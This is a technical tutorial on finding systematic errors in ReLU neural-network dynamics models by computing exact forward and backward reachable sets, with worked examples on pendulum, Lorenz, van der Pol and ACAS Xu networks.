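# Using reachable sets to detect systematic errors in learned dynamics models

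## Learned dynamics models and the errors that averages hide

A learned dynamics model is a neural network that predicts how a system will change over one short step of time. Its input is the system's current state, meaning the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and its output is the state one step later. For a swinging pendulum, the state is the angle and the angular velocity. In symbols, the model is

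x(t+1) = f(x(t)),

or x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) when there is also a control input u, such as a motor's torque. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the same object a transition model. Engineers build such models when the equations of motion are unknown or slow to solve, and use them to forecast or to try out actions before taking them. The true system, g, is the physical device or trusted simulator that f should imitate.

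### Training on one step, predicting many

The usual training method starts from recorded trajectories, with each pair of consecutive states as one example. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mean squared difference between the predicted next state and the recorded one. Biswas (2026) writes out this procedure in full in *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models*.

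To predict more than one step ahead, the user feeds the model's output back in as its next input. This is called a rollout, and T steps from state x give f^T(x), meaning f applied T times. During training, every prediction starts from a state that the true system visited, whereas in a rollout, every prediction after the first starts from the model's own output, including its errors. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, describe how this can magnify one-step errors until the forecast is useless.

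The models can be very small. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, studied a network with one hidden layer of 12 units that predicts a damped pendulum's state 0.1 seconds ahead. They applied it 50 times in a row to predict five seconds ahead.

Theirs is a ReLU network (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit"). Each hidden layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants and replaces anything negative with zero:

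z_i = max(0, W_i z_(i−1) + b_i).

The last layer has no max. As long as no hidden unit switches between zero and positive, the network is a linear map plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise affine, meaning that its input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions with one such formula in each. Fifty copies of a ReLU network placed end to end make a larger ReLU network, so the 50-step rollout is piecewise affine too.

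A toy case with two hidden units shows most of what can go wrong. Suppose the true system halves its state at every step, g(x) = 0.5x, and training has produced

f(x) = 0.5·max(0, x) − 0.6·max(0, −x).

For positive x the model is perfect. For negative x it multiplies by 0.6 where it should multiply by 0.5.

### Random and systematic error

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement science, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and JCGM notes that people generally assume it averages to zero.

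These definitions need some adapting for a neural network. A network of the kind above always gives the same output for the same input, so by the letter of the definition all of its error is systematic. A more useful definition considers how the error f(x) − g(x) varies from one state to another. Errors whose sign flips haphazardly between neighbouring states partly cancel along a trajectory, but errors with a regular pattern over the state space, as in the toy model, may not. A systematic error in a dynamics model is therefore one that has such a pattern and does not average out over many steps.

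Two models can have the same mean squared one-step error but drift by very different amounts, because squaring removes the sign of each error. Suppose both are wrong by 0.01 at every step, in a system that neither amplifies nor shrinks errors. After 50 steps, a model that always errs upwards is off by 0.5, while one that errs up or down at random is typically off by about 0.07.

*A Response Theory Probe for Learned Stochastic AI Simulators, Tested on Lorenz-63* (Böger, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example from a trained network. The paper uses a noisy version of the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of atmospheric convection whose trajectories circle one wing of a butterfly-shaped region for a while and then cross to the other. One network learned the system's rate of change from differences between states 0.01 time units apart. Such differences give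 the average rate over the step, which is slightly different from the rate at its start. The network learned the average rate, and its error matched the formula for that bias to within about 7% in each variable. It got stuck on one wing in 33 of 80 rollouts. Held-out data from the same recording would carry the same bias, so a one-step test on that data would not detect the error.

### Why a good test score can hide a systematic error

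The usual check on a trained model is its average error on held-out data. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) write the quantity this score estimates as an expectation over the data distribution, so the score weights each part of the state space by how often the data visited it. Suppose the toy model's test states lie between −1 and 1, but only 5% of them are negative. The root-mean-square error is then about 0.013, under 5% of the typical size of the next state, even though every prediction on the negative side is a fifth too large.

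A low average error may be misleading even when the data are dense and representative. Park and his co-authors trained a network on 10,000 points from the noise-free Lorenz system and measured an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points. Yet the network's long trajectories resembled almost no trajectory of the true system. They then trained a second network to match the derivatives of the dynamics as well as the values. To compare each model's long-run distribution of states with the true one, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It was 19.0 for the first network and 0.68 for the second. The first network's values were nearly right but its derivatives were wrong, and the derivatives determine how an error grows or shrinks over time.

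How fast errors can grow follows from a short calculation. Let ε be the largest one-step error, and let L be the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two states (its Lipschitz constant). At each step the existing gap between rollout and truth grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds at most ε of new error. After H steps the gap is therefore at most

ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

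*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate. Over 50 steps, the bound is more than 1,100 times ε with L = 1.1 and less than 10 times ε with L = 0.9. These are worst cases, and errors in real rollouts are often smaller. But ε has to be the largest one-step error anywhere the trajectories go, and an average error on test data does not bound it.

Biswas measured separately how much error the models added and how much they amplified. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos in space and time, a plain feedforward network and a neural differential equation both had a mean squared error of 0.054 early in the rollout. Over the full horizon, the feedforward network's error was 0.445 and the neural differential equation's was 0.231. A recurrent network in the same comparison damped small disturbances at most of the sampled states but still did worse than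 both, because disturbances in a chaotic system should grow at a certain rate.

Running the model from many starting states and checking each run, instead of averaging the errors, is worth doing and can find errors, but it cannot show that there are none because it leaves the states in between untested. For a pendulum, a thousand starting states on an even grid, with angles from −90° to 90° and velocities from −90 to 90 degrees per second, are nearly six degrees apart in angle and nearly six degrees per second apart in velocity. In a system with four state variables, a grid of a thousand states would allow fewer than six values of each variable. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) write in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that sampling is popular in industry because it scales, but that it gives no formal guarantee.

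### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis closes those gaps by following a whole region of states at once. The forward reachable set of a starting region X after T steps holds every state the model can then be in:

F_T(X) = { f^T(x) : x in X }.

The backward reachable set of a target region Y, also known as its preimage, holds every starting state from which the model is in Y after T steps:

B_T(Y) = { x : f^T(x) in Y }.

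The backward definition does not require running the network in reverse, which may be impossible because several starting states can lead to the same end state. When a disturbance also affects the next state, "leads to Y" becomes ambiguous, so Akinwande et al. define two backward sets: the states that end in Y under every possible disturbance, and the larger set of states that end in Y under at least one.

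In the toy case, the target is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 and the horizon is five steps. The true system reaches the target from anywhere between −3.2 and 3.2, but the model reaches it only from between about −1.29 and 3.2. An error that barely showed in the test score has removed more than half of the starting points below zero.

Those endpoints are exact, and an algorithm can also compute exact sets for a ReLU network of modest size. "Exact" means that the computed set equals the model's reachable set, which may differ from the true system's. The interval from −1.29 to 3.2 is exact for the model f, even though it is badly wrong for the true system g.

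Exact reachable sets may take too much computation for larger networks. The alternatives are outer approximations, which are guaranteed to contain the reachable set, and inner approximations, which are guaranteed to lie inside it. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, explain that an outer approximation is enough for a safety proof because if it stays clear of an obstacle, so does the reachable set inside it. If the outer approximation touches the obstacle, the reachable set may still be clear. Every state in an inner approximation belongs to the reachable set, but it may omit others. For the toy model's backward set, the interval from −1.5 to 3.5 is an outer approximation, which proves that a start at −2 misses the target. The interval from −1 to 3 is an inner approximation, which proves that a start at 2 reaches the target.

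### Symmetry as something known in advance

Anyone who knew g could see at once that the toy model's backward set is wrong. In practice, nobody can write g down, but people often know some of its properties, such as its symmetries.

A model is equivariant under a transformation S if transforming the state and then stepping gives the same result as stepping and then transforming: f(Sx) = S f(x). For reflection through zero this reads

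f(−x) = −f(x).

An ordinary damped pendulum has this property when the reflection flips both the angle and the angular velocity. Gravity's pull and the damping then both change sign, so the mirrored motion is also possible. The toy model lacks this property because f(1) = 0.5 but f(−1) = −0.6.

The Lorenz equations have a similar symmetry, in which x and y change sign and z stays the same, and Böger and colleagues found that a fitted model broke it. The model was a sparse regression, which builds equations from a small set of polynomial terms. Fitted to 100 time units of data, it acquired constant terms of −3.4 in the equation for x and 3.1 in the equation for y, where the true equations have none. These constants break the symmetry because they do not change sign when x and y do. The model's balance between the two wings was 0.416, while 50 independent runs of the true system stayed between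 0.487 and 0.517. With a hundred times as much data, the model's balance was 0.494, within that range.

The network that got stuck on one wing is a less clear case. A perfectly symmetric model could also get stuck, with an equal chance of either wing, so one lopsided trajectory is weak evidence of a broken symmetry. A lopsided exact reachable set is much stronger evidence because it covers the mirror image of every starting point.

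### Models of the system and controllers of the system

Most published work on reachability with neural networks studies policies, which choose actions, rather than learned dynamics models. Vincent and Schwager (2025) point out in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, the journal version of their work, that robots also use networks as transition models and estimators of the current state. In Everett and colleagues' setting, the network picks the control input, while the plant (the system being controlled) obeys equations with known matrices. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's friendly competition between verification tools, in which four tools took on 12 benchmarks, all of them neural network controllers acting on plants with given dynamics.

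The mathematics carries over easily, since a plant and its controller together also map one state to the next. But a surprising result has to be read differently. If the plant's equations are right and an exact reachable set enters a forbidden region, the controller is at fault. If the dynamics are learned, the danger may be real or the model may be wrong. Some systems have both possible sources of error. In an example from *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), one small recurrent network stands in for a pair of carts with springs and dampers and a second for their controller, so an unexpected set could come from an error in either network.

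Using reachable sets to find errors in a learned model therefore takes more than computing them:

1. Compute the model's forward or backward sets for a region that matters, such as the neighbourhood of a resting position.
2. Compare them with something known about the true system. This may be a symmetry, a known equilibrium or a batch of measurements, in which case the requirement that the model's sets contain everything the true system does goes by the name of reachset conformance.
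3. Where the two disagree, work out which states, and which pieces of the network, are responsible.
4. Correct the model, or keep it and have the controller leave room for the error.

Vincent and Schwager took the first two steps with their pendulum. Its backward reachable set contained only positive starting angles, and they suggested that such findings could inform retraining or control.

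## Breaking a ReLU model into affine pieces

A ReLU network divides its input space into polyhedral regions and applies a single affine map on each. Given a list of these regions and their maps, we can use ordinary geometry to work out which states lead where. The trained weights define the list only implicitly, so an algorithm has to extract it.

### One affine map for each pattern of units

A hidden unit's preactivation is its weighted sum plus its constant, before the max is applied. The unit is "on" when its preactivation is positive and "off" otherwise. The activation pattern is a string with a one for each unit that is on and a zero for each unit that is off.

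Once the pattern is fixed, the max disappears. An on unit multiplies its preactivation by 1 and an off unit multiplies it by 0, so layer i becomes

z_i = D_i (W_i z_(i−1) + b_i),

where D_i is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every on unit and a 0 for every off unit. Each layer's output is then an affine function of the network's input, z_i = M_i x + m_i. Starting from M_0 = I and m_0 = 0, the layers give

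M_i = D_i W_i M_(i−1) and m_i = D_i (W_i m_(i−1) + b_i).

The last layer has no max, so the whole network equals Cx + d, with

C = W_L M_(L−1) and d = W_L m_(L−1) + b_L.

Written out, C is the product of the masked weight matrices, W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D_1 W_1.

The same calculation gives the region where this formula holds. The preactivation of unit j in layer i is a·x + c, where a is row j of W_i M_(i−1) and c is entry j of W_i m_(i−1) + b_i. If the unit is on, x must satisfy a·x + c ≥ 0, and if it is off, a·x + c ≤ 0. Each condition defines a half-space, everything on one side of a line (with two inputs) or a plane (with three). The boundary can belong to both sides because the unit outputs zero there whether it counts as on or off. The region for a pattern is the set of inputs that satisfy all N inequalities, one per hidden unit.

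A one-state network with two hidden units is small enough to do by hand:

f(x) = 0.9·max(0, x) − 0.8·max(0, −x).

Here W_1 is the column (1, −1), W_2 is the row (0.9, −0.8) and there are no constants. With only the first unit on, C = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and both inequalities reduce to x ≥ 0. With only the second unit on, C = (−0.8) × (−1) = 0.8, and both reduce to x ≤ 0. The other two patterns, both on and both off, hold only at x = 0. The network has two regions, with slopes 0.9 and 0.8. As a dynamics model, it shrinks a positive state by a tenth at each step and a negative state by a fifth.

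### Marching from region to region

Testing all 2^N patterns is hopeless for a network of any size. Reachable Polyhedral Marching, the algorithm of Vincent and Schwager, visits only patterns that occur, by walking from each region to its neighbours. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a six-unit example that is convenient for following the steps. It has two inputs, x and y, and one output, so it is not a dynamics model, but its regions work in the same way. Writing p for preactivations and z for outputs, the units are

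- layer 1: p1 = x, p2 = y, p3 = −y
- layer 2: p4 = −z1 + z2 − z3, p5 = z2, p6 = z3

and the network's output is z4 − z5 + z6.

1. **Start from one point.** Run the network on any input inside a region. At x = 2, y = 1, units 1, 2 and 5 are on, so the pattern is 110010.
2. **Build its region.** Unit 1 contributes x ≥ 0, unit 4 contributes y ≤ x, and units 2, 3 and 5 all contribute y ≥ 0. Unit 6 contributes 0 ≤ 0, which is always true. The masked product gives the output as −y.
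3. **Remove redundant inequalities.** Delete duplicates first, since two copies of one inequality make each other look unnecessary. Then take each remaining inequality a·x ≤ b, drop it, and find the largest value a·x can take under the others. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with fast standard solvers. If the maximum is no more than b, the others already imply the inequality. Here x ≥ 0 follows from y ≥ 0 and y ≤ x, which leaves the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x with two faces.
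4. **Cross each remaining face.** Find which units switch there, and so the pattern on the other side. Crossing y = x switches unit 4 alone and gives 110110, where the output is −x.
5. **Repeat.** Put every pattern not seen before on a waiting list, and process the list until it is empty.

To study a bounded set of states, the user adds the set's walls to the inequalities and does not cross them.

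When the list is empty, the walk has found every region. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a convex area cut by flat boundaries, and the idea carries over to a whole network. A straight line can be drawn from a point in one region to a point in any other. If the line passes through a corner where several boundaries meet, moving its end slightly makes it cross them one at a time. The line then runs through a chain of neighbouring regions, so a search that always explores unseen neighbours must eventually reach the region at the other end.

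The third step takes most of the computing time and may need one linear program per unit. Most of the inequalities are redundant. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all weights a region has on average at most 2n faces, where n is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. A network with 300 units and five inputs has 300 inequalities per region but, on average, at most ten faces per region. Vincent and Schwager avoid many of the linear programs by first fitting a box around the region and discarding inequalities that the whole box satisfies, which removes up to 90% of the redundant ones.

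Exactness is also limited in practice because linear-program solvers normally work with rounded numbers. Gaines and Bi slightly loosen the inequality being tested to reduce the resulting errors, but the method could still miss a region thinner than the solver's tolerance.

### Why several units can switch at one face

Crossing a face can require flipping more units than the one whose inequality defines it. In the two-slope network, both units have their boundary at x = 0, so crossing it changes the pattern from 10 to 01. Flipping only the first unit gives 00, which fits only the point x = 0.

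Flipping every unit with that boundary repairs this case but not all cases, as Vincent and Schwager explain in their 2020 paper. It can fail when there are units like unit 6 above, whose preactivation is zero throughout the wedge because unit 3 is off. Unit 6's inequality is then 0 ≤ 0, which has no boundary. Below the line y = 0, unit 3 is on, so unit 6 has preactivation −y and must also be on. The correct pattern below the wedge is therefore 101001, and units 2, 3, 5 and 6 all switch at one face. Flipping only units 2, 3 and 5 leaves unit 6 off, which requires y ≥ 0, while unit 2 requires y ≤ 0, so only points on the line y = 0 satisfy both.

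The network has five regions with non-zero area, three above y = 0 and two below. The left-hand crossing of y = 0 fails for the same reason, so a search that started in the wedge and discarded flat results would stop after finding the upper three. This bug is especially bad when looking for systematic errors, because a reachable set computed from only the upper three regions would be lopsided even if the model were symmetric.

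The neighbour theorem in Vincent and Schwager's journal version determines which units can switch. Suppose the current region lies on the a·x ≤ b side of the shared face.

- A unit keeps its state if its inequality in the current region is neither a·x ≤ b (up to scaling) nor the empty 0 ≤ 0.
- For every other unit, the inequality in the new region must be either the opposite one, a·x ≥ b, or empty. The algorithm sets the unit's state so that this holds.

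The proof uses the continuity of each unit's preactivation. If the preactivation is nonzero on the shared face, it keeps the same sign just beyond it. If it is zero everywhere on the face, the new region's formula for it must also be zero there, so that formula is a multiple of a·x − b. The algorithm goes through the layers in order because each unit's new formula depends on the updated states of units in earlier layers.

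The journal version also avoids an error in the 2020 rule, which flipped each of these units unless its new formula was zero. For example, a second-layer unit with preactivation max(0, y) + max(0, −y) = |y| has its boundary at y = 0 but is on for both positive and negative y, so flipping it would be wrong. The theorem handles this case correctly because it fixes the half-space and derives the unit's state from that.

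How often this matters depends on the network. Gaines and Bi show that for almost all weights, exactly one unit switches at each face. Several boundaries coincide in the examples above because every constant is zero, but boundaries would rarely coincide in a trained network with non-zero constants. Yet Vincent and Schwager report that empty inequalities are common in practice. The extra check takes little computation, and a missed region could be mistaken for a fault in the model.

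### Region by region or layer by layer

Other exact methods start with the whole input set as one piece and pass it through the network one layer at a time. At each unit, they split the pieces that the unit's boundary cuts and set the unit's output to zero on the off side. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach. A face lattice records a piece's corners, edges and faces and how they fit together, which makes it quicker to find where a boundary cuts the piece.

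Working layer by layer takes more memory than marching. A later unit may split any piece again, so the method must keep all the pieces and their affine maps until the end. Marching finishes each region before starting the next, so it can write the region and its map to disk and keep only the activation pattern in memory, which takes under 40 bytes for 300 units.

The order also determines which results are available if the computation stops early. A layer-by-layer run that stops midway has produced pieces of some hidden layer but no outputs, while a marching run has produced the exact map on every region it has visited. With the map on any of these regions, the user can compute where the region's states go or which of them end in a target.

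Vincent and Schwager measured the effect on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue collision-avoidance advisories to unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, five possible advisories and 300 hidden units. The safety property they tested was that a network never advises "Clear of Conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They compared marching with the face-lattice method and two general-purpose verification tools, Reluplex and Marabou, running each on a single core. Times are in seconds.

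| Network | Property holds? | Marching | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1,7 | No | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N1,8 | No | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N3,8 | Yes | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N5,6 | Yes | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

Marching found existing violations hundreds of times faster than the face-lattice method because it could stop at the first unsafe region. When there was no violation, it had to visit every region and took about twice as long. The test covered only four networks and one property, and the 0.01-second time depended on reaching a violation early in the walk. The networks were also controllers, not dynamics models.

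For a dynamics model, the benefit of stopping early depends on the type of error. A partial run may find a region of states that the model sends somewhere impossible, and one such region is enough to prove a fault. But showing that no negative starting angle leads to the target, as in the pendulum result, requires searching all the negative angles.

Wei and colleagues' AffineLens combines the two approaches. It goes through the network layer by layer, but inside each region from the previous layer it moves between neighbouring cells. If it always processes the most recently found region next, it completes some regions early, much as marching does.

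### How the number of regions grows

N units have 2^N conceivable patterns, but the boundaries can produce far fewer regions. For one hidden layer of m units with n inputs, the number is exactly

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from m, provided that the boundaries are in general position (none parallel, no unusual coincidences). With its 12 units and two inputs, the one-step pendulum model can therefore have at most 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 regions, out of 4,096 patterns.

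For deeper networks, Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) bounds the average number of regions per unit volume by (TN)^n / n!. T depends on the sizes of the network's gradients and the spread of its constants, and depth does not appear in the formula. The theorem applies to networks with random weights, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. A network with three layers of 32 units (N = 96) and two inputs (n = 2) started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, as predicted. Training it to memorise random labels changed the number by no more than a small factor. The rule of thumb that a network has closer to N^n regions than 2^N comes from these results. Dividing N^n by n! makes the estimate more accurate, and the correction is large when n is large.

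The rule agrees fairly well with complete counts. In the table, the van der Pol model is a network that Vincent and Schwager trained to imitate a standard two-variable oscillator. The other non-pendulum rows come from Gaines and Bi, who trained networks on artificial clusters of points and on California house prices.

| Network | Inputs n | Units N | N^n / n! | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
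| Van der Pol, 1 step | 2 | 40 | 800 | 248 |
| Van der Pol, 10 steps | 2 | 400 | 80,000 | 33,946 |
| Damped pendulum, 50 steps | 2 | 600 | 180,000 | 2,781 |
| Clusters, 4 inputs | 4 | 64 | 700,000 | 624,000 (average) |
| Clusters, 5 inputs | 5 | 64 | 8.9 million | 5.03 million (average) |
| House prices | 8 | 128 | 1.8 trillion | stopped after 8 million |

The pendulum has far fewer regions than the rule predicts, partly because the count covers only starting angles and velocities within 90 of zero. Damping probably also contributes by drawing the states into a small area where the later copies of the network have few boundaries.

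Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a region in use, so counts from different papers may not be comparable. Their six-unit example has seven activation patterns, but two hold only on half-lines. The remaining five give regions with area, and these share three affine maps. Stargalla and colleagues also prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, even a rough count is hard in the worst case. A user may therefore be unable to estimate, even roughly, how long a run will take.

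Large models with two state variables are still manageable. Vincent and Schwager enumerated 93,298 regions of a model of an aircraft taxiing under camera control, which took 44 hours on a desktop computer. Each region took about 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the 50-step pendulum, because a larger network needs more and larger linear programs per region.

Additional state variables increase the computation much more because n is the exponent. In the cluster networks, going from four inputs to five multiplied the number of regions by eight with the same number of units. At the pendulum's 0.03 seconds per region, the house-price network's estimated 1.8 trillion regions would take more than 1,700 years. A six-joint robot arm has 12 state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint. By the same rule, a model of it with only 100 units would have about 2 × 10^15 regions. Any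 control inputs also add to n.

Predicting T steps needs T copies of the network, so the rule predicts T^n times as many regions as one step. For 50 steps, that is 2,500 times as many with two state variables and over six million with four. Complete enumeration is therefore realistic for models with a few state variables, or for a small part of a larger model's state space.

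## Exact forward and backward sets over many time steps

With a list of regions and their affine maps, the user can compute reachable sets one region at a time. Each region is the set of states x that satisfy Ax ≤ b, and inside it the next state is y = Cx + d. The forward set is the union of the regions' images under their maps. The backward set contains every state, from any region, whose next state is in the target set.

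### Going forward

When C has an inverse, every y in the image comes from exactly one x, which is C^(−1)(y − d). Substituting this into Ax ≤ b gives the image:

A C^(−1) y ≤ b + A C^(−1) d.

C has no inverse when the model flattens the region. This happens, for example, if only one unit is on in some hidden layer of a model with two state variables, because everything after that layer depends on a single number. The image is still

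{ y : y = Cx + d for some x with Ax ≤ b },

but finding its inequalities now requires projection, which means eliminating x. Fourier–Motzkin elimination does this one variable at a time. It rewrites the inequalities as lower and upper bounds on the variable, then requires every lower bound to be at most every upper bound.

Suppose the region is the triangle x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and the model gives y1 = x1 + 2x2 and y2 = 0. Replacing x1 with y1 − 2x2 shows that x2 must be at least 0, at least y1 − 1 and at most y1/2. Pairing each lower bound with the upper bound gives 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 2. Since y2 = 0, the triangle's image is a line segment. With more variables, each elimination can create many more inequalities than it removes. Vincent and Schwager therefore use the inverse where one exists and block elimination, a projection method, elsewhere.

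They computed the 50-step forward set of their pendulum model for starting angles within 90° of zero and velocities within 90° per second of zero. The computation took 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. The forward set lay entirely inside the box of starting states, which proves that every trajectory starting in the box is in it again after 50 steps, and therefore after 100, 150 and so on. It does not prove that trajectories stay inside the box in between.

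### Going backward

Now let Ay ≤ b describe the target. A state x in the region lands in the target if A(Cx + d) ≤ b, which rearranges to

ACx ≤ b − Ad.

The affine map is valid only inside its own region, so the user adds the region's inequalities to these. The result is one piece of the backward set.

Computing the backward set doesn't require inverting C or the network, because substituting Cx + d for f(x) turns the condition on f(x) into a condition on x. If C is zero, for instance, the whole region maps to the single point d. The inequalities then no longer contain x, so either the whole region belongs to the backward set or none of it does.

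Backward sets are also easier to measure than forward sets. The pieces of a backward set lie in different regions and can share only boundaries, so the set's area is the sum of their areas. Forward images of different regions may overlap, so adding their areas can count the same area more than once.

The two-slope network from the previous section multiplies positive states by 0.9 and negative states by 0.8. Suppose the true system is g(x) = 0.85x and the target is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1.

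In the positive region, 0.9x lies in the target when x is between −0.111 and 0.111, and restricting x to the region leaves the interval from 0 to 0.111. In the negative region, 0.8x lies in the target when x is between −0.125 and 0.125, and the same restriction leaves −0.125 to 0. The one-step backward set is the union of the two, the interval from −0.125 to 0.111. Without the restriction, the result would be the symmetric interval from −0.125 to 0.125, which hides the fault.

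Using each backward set as the next target gives the sets for longer horizons:

| Steps | Model's backward set | True system's backward set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 to 0.111 | −0.118 to 0.118 |
| 2 | −0.156 to 0.123 | −0.138 to 0.138 |
| 5 | −0.305 to 0.169 | −0.225 to 0.225 |
| 10 | −0.931 to 0.287 | −0.508 to 0.508 |

After ten steps the model's backward set is about [−0.93, 0.29], while the true one is about [−0.51, 0.51]. The one-step error, f(x) − g(x), is 0.05|x| on both sides of zero, so comparing its average size for positive and negative states would show no difference. But the error is never negative, so it pushes positive states away from the target and negative states towards it. The left end of the backward set is 1.125 times as far from zero as the right end after one step, and 1.125^10, or about 3.2, times as far after ten.

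### Joining copies or stepping back

The results in the table came from stepping the set back one step at a time. The alternative is to join T copies of the network into one deep network and find the T-step backward set in a single pass. The last layer of each copy and the first weighted sum of the next are both affine, so they merge into one layer. If one copy has N hidden units, the joined network has TN.

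Ten chained copies of the two-slope network have 20 hidden units but only two linear regions, because no state ever changes sign. The slopes in these regions are 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349 and 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, and dividing 0.1 by each gives the last row of the table.

The computation is harder for most models. With the ten-step van der Pol model, Vincent and Schwager needed 16 minutes to find the states that reach a small neighbourhood of the resting point. They cut this to one minute with a shortcut for homeomorphisms, which are continuous maps with a continuous inverse. For such a map, the backward set of a connected target is also connected. The search can therefore start inside the backward set and expand only from regions that contain part of it. In this case, it explored 2,735 of the 33,946 regions.

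To check that the shortcut is valid, they compute the determinants of the top-left 1×1 block of C, the top-left 2×2 block, and so on up to the whole matrix. If each determinant has the same nonzero sign in every region, the model is a homeomorphism. Several of their models passed this test, although nothing in the training encouraged it.

A model that flattens a region onto a line has no inverse there. For many physical systems the flattening is also an error, because two different states of a system that follows a smooth differential equation never merge in finite time, though the error may be small.

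Stepping back needs only the one-step model's regions, which it reuses at every step. Each step applies the preimage formula to every polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) in the current backward set, once for each region the polytope might come from. Before any merging, each resulting piece lies inside a single region of the joined network, so there are never more pieces than regions in that network. There are usually far fewer, because stepping back drops every region that misses the target.

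The difficulty is the number of polytope-region pairs to check. Vincent and Schwager computed a 51-step backward reachable set for the 93,298-region taxiing model, and the result consisted of 13,805 polytopes. Computing one more step by testing every polytope against every region would take about 1.3 billion intersections. They kept the work manageable by exploiting connectedness again and by merging the polytopes into as few as possible after each step.

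Joining 51 copies of that model would probably have been infeasible. By the earlier rule of thumb, the joined network would have about 240 million regions, which would take 13 years to enumerate even at the one-step model's speed. The true count could be much lower, as it was for the pendulum.

Stepping back also produces every intermediate set, which helps find errors because the user can see at which horizon a mismatch first appears. Joining copies is simpler when only one horizon matters and the model is small.

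The two methods can also give different answers if the user confines the calculation to a box of states. In the joined network, the box limits only the starting state. Stepping back applies the limit at every step, so it excludes trajectories that leave the box and return. A pendulum that starts at 89° and is still swinging outwards may do this. The box should be large enough that no relevant trajectory leaves it.

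### Hybrid zonotopes

Both methods produce a list of polytopes, whereas a hybrid zonotope describes their union in one expression. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, used hybrid zonotopes to represent exact backward sets without enumerating regions.

An ordinary zonotope is a centre point c plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, its generators, where each weight can be anything from −1 to 1. With two generators in the plane it is a parallelogram. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose weights must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that tie the weights together:

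Z = { c + Gξ + Hs : every ξ_i in [−1, 1], every s_j = −1 or 1, Aξ + Bs = b }.

The columns of G are the continuous generators, and the columns of H are the binary generators. Each choice of binary weights gives one convex piece, which may be empty, so k binary generators can describe up to 2^k pieces.

This suits ReLU networks because the graph of one unit consists of two straight pieces. If the preactivation z lies between −α and β, the graph is flat from −α to 0 and then rises with slope one from 0 to β. In the published version of their letter, Zhang and colleagues describe it with four continuous weights and one binary weight s:

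- z = (β/2)(1 − ξ1) − (α/2)(ξ2 + s)
- max(0, z) = (β/2)(1 − ξ1)
- ξ1 + ξ3 = 1 + s
- ξ2 + ξ4 = 1 − s

If s = 1, the third line forces ξ1 to equal 1, because no weight can exceed 1. The unit's output is then 0, and z ranges from −α to 0 as ξ2 varies. If s = −1, the last line forces ξ2 to equal 1, and the output equals z, which ranges from 0 to β. The binary weight thus indicates whether the unit is active, as the unit's digit in the activation pattern does.

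Building the graph of a whole network, meaning the set of all pairs (x, f(x)), takes only matrix operations:

1. Write the box of starting states as a zonotope, with one generator per state variable.
2. Apply the first layer's weights and constants to the centre and the generators, which gives the set of preactivations.
3. Attach a copy of the ReLU graph to each unit, with an equation that sets its z equal to that unit's preactivation.
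4. Pass the outputs to the next layer and repeat. The last layer has no ReLU, so only its weights and constants apply.
5. Stack the starting state on top of the final output. Both depend on the same weights, so each x stays paired with its own f(x).

The backward set follows directly. Write the output half of the graph as c_y + G_y w, where w now collects all the weights, continuous and binary, and write the target as c_Y + G_Y v in the same way. Adding the equation

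c_y + G_y w = c_Y + G_Y v

keeps only the pairs whose output lies in the target. The other half, c_x + G_x w, is then the backward set. This is another hybrid zonotope, which can serve as the target for the next step back.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for a linear plant with a neural network controller. A learned dynamics model is the special case in which the plant's next state is the network's output.

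The expression grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the 2023 preprint, each step of a model with N hidden units adds 6N continuous generators, N binary generators and 5N equations, plus a few for the box and the target. The published version reduces these to 4N continuous generators and 3N equations. For a pendulum model with 12 hidden units, the 50-step set has 600 binary generators under both formulas, with 3,702 continuous generators under the preprint's and 2,502 under the published one.

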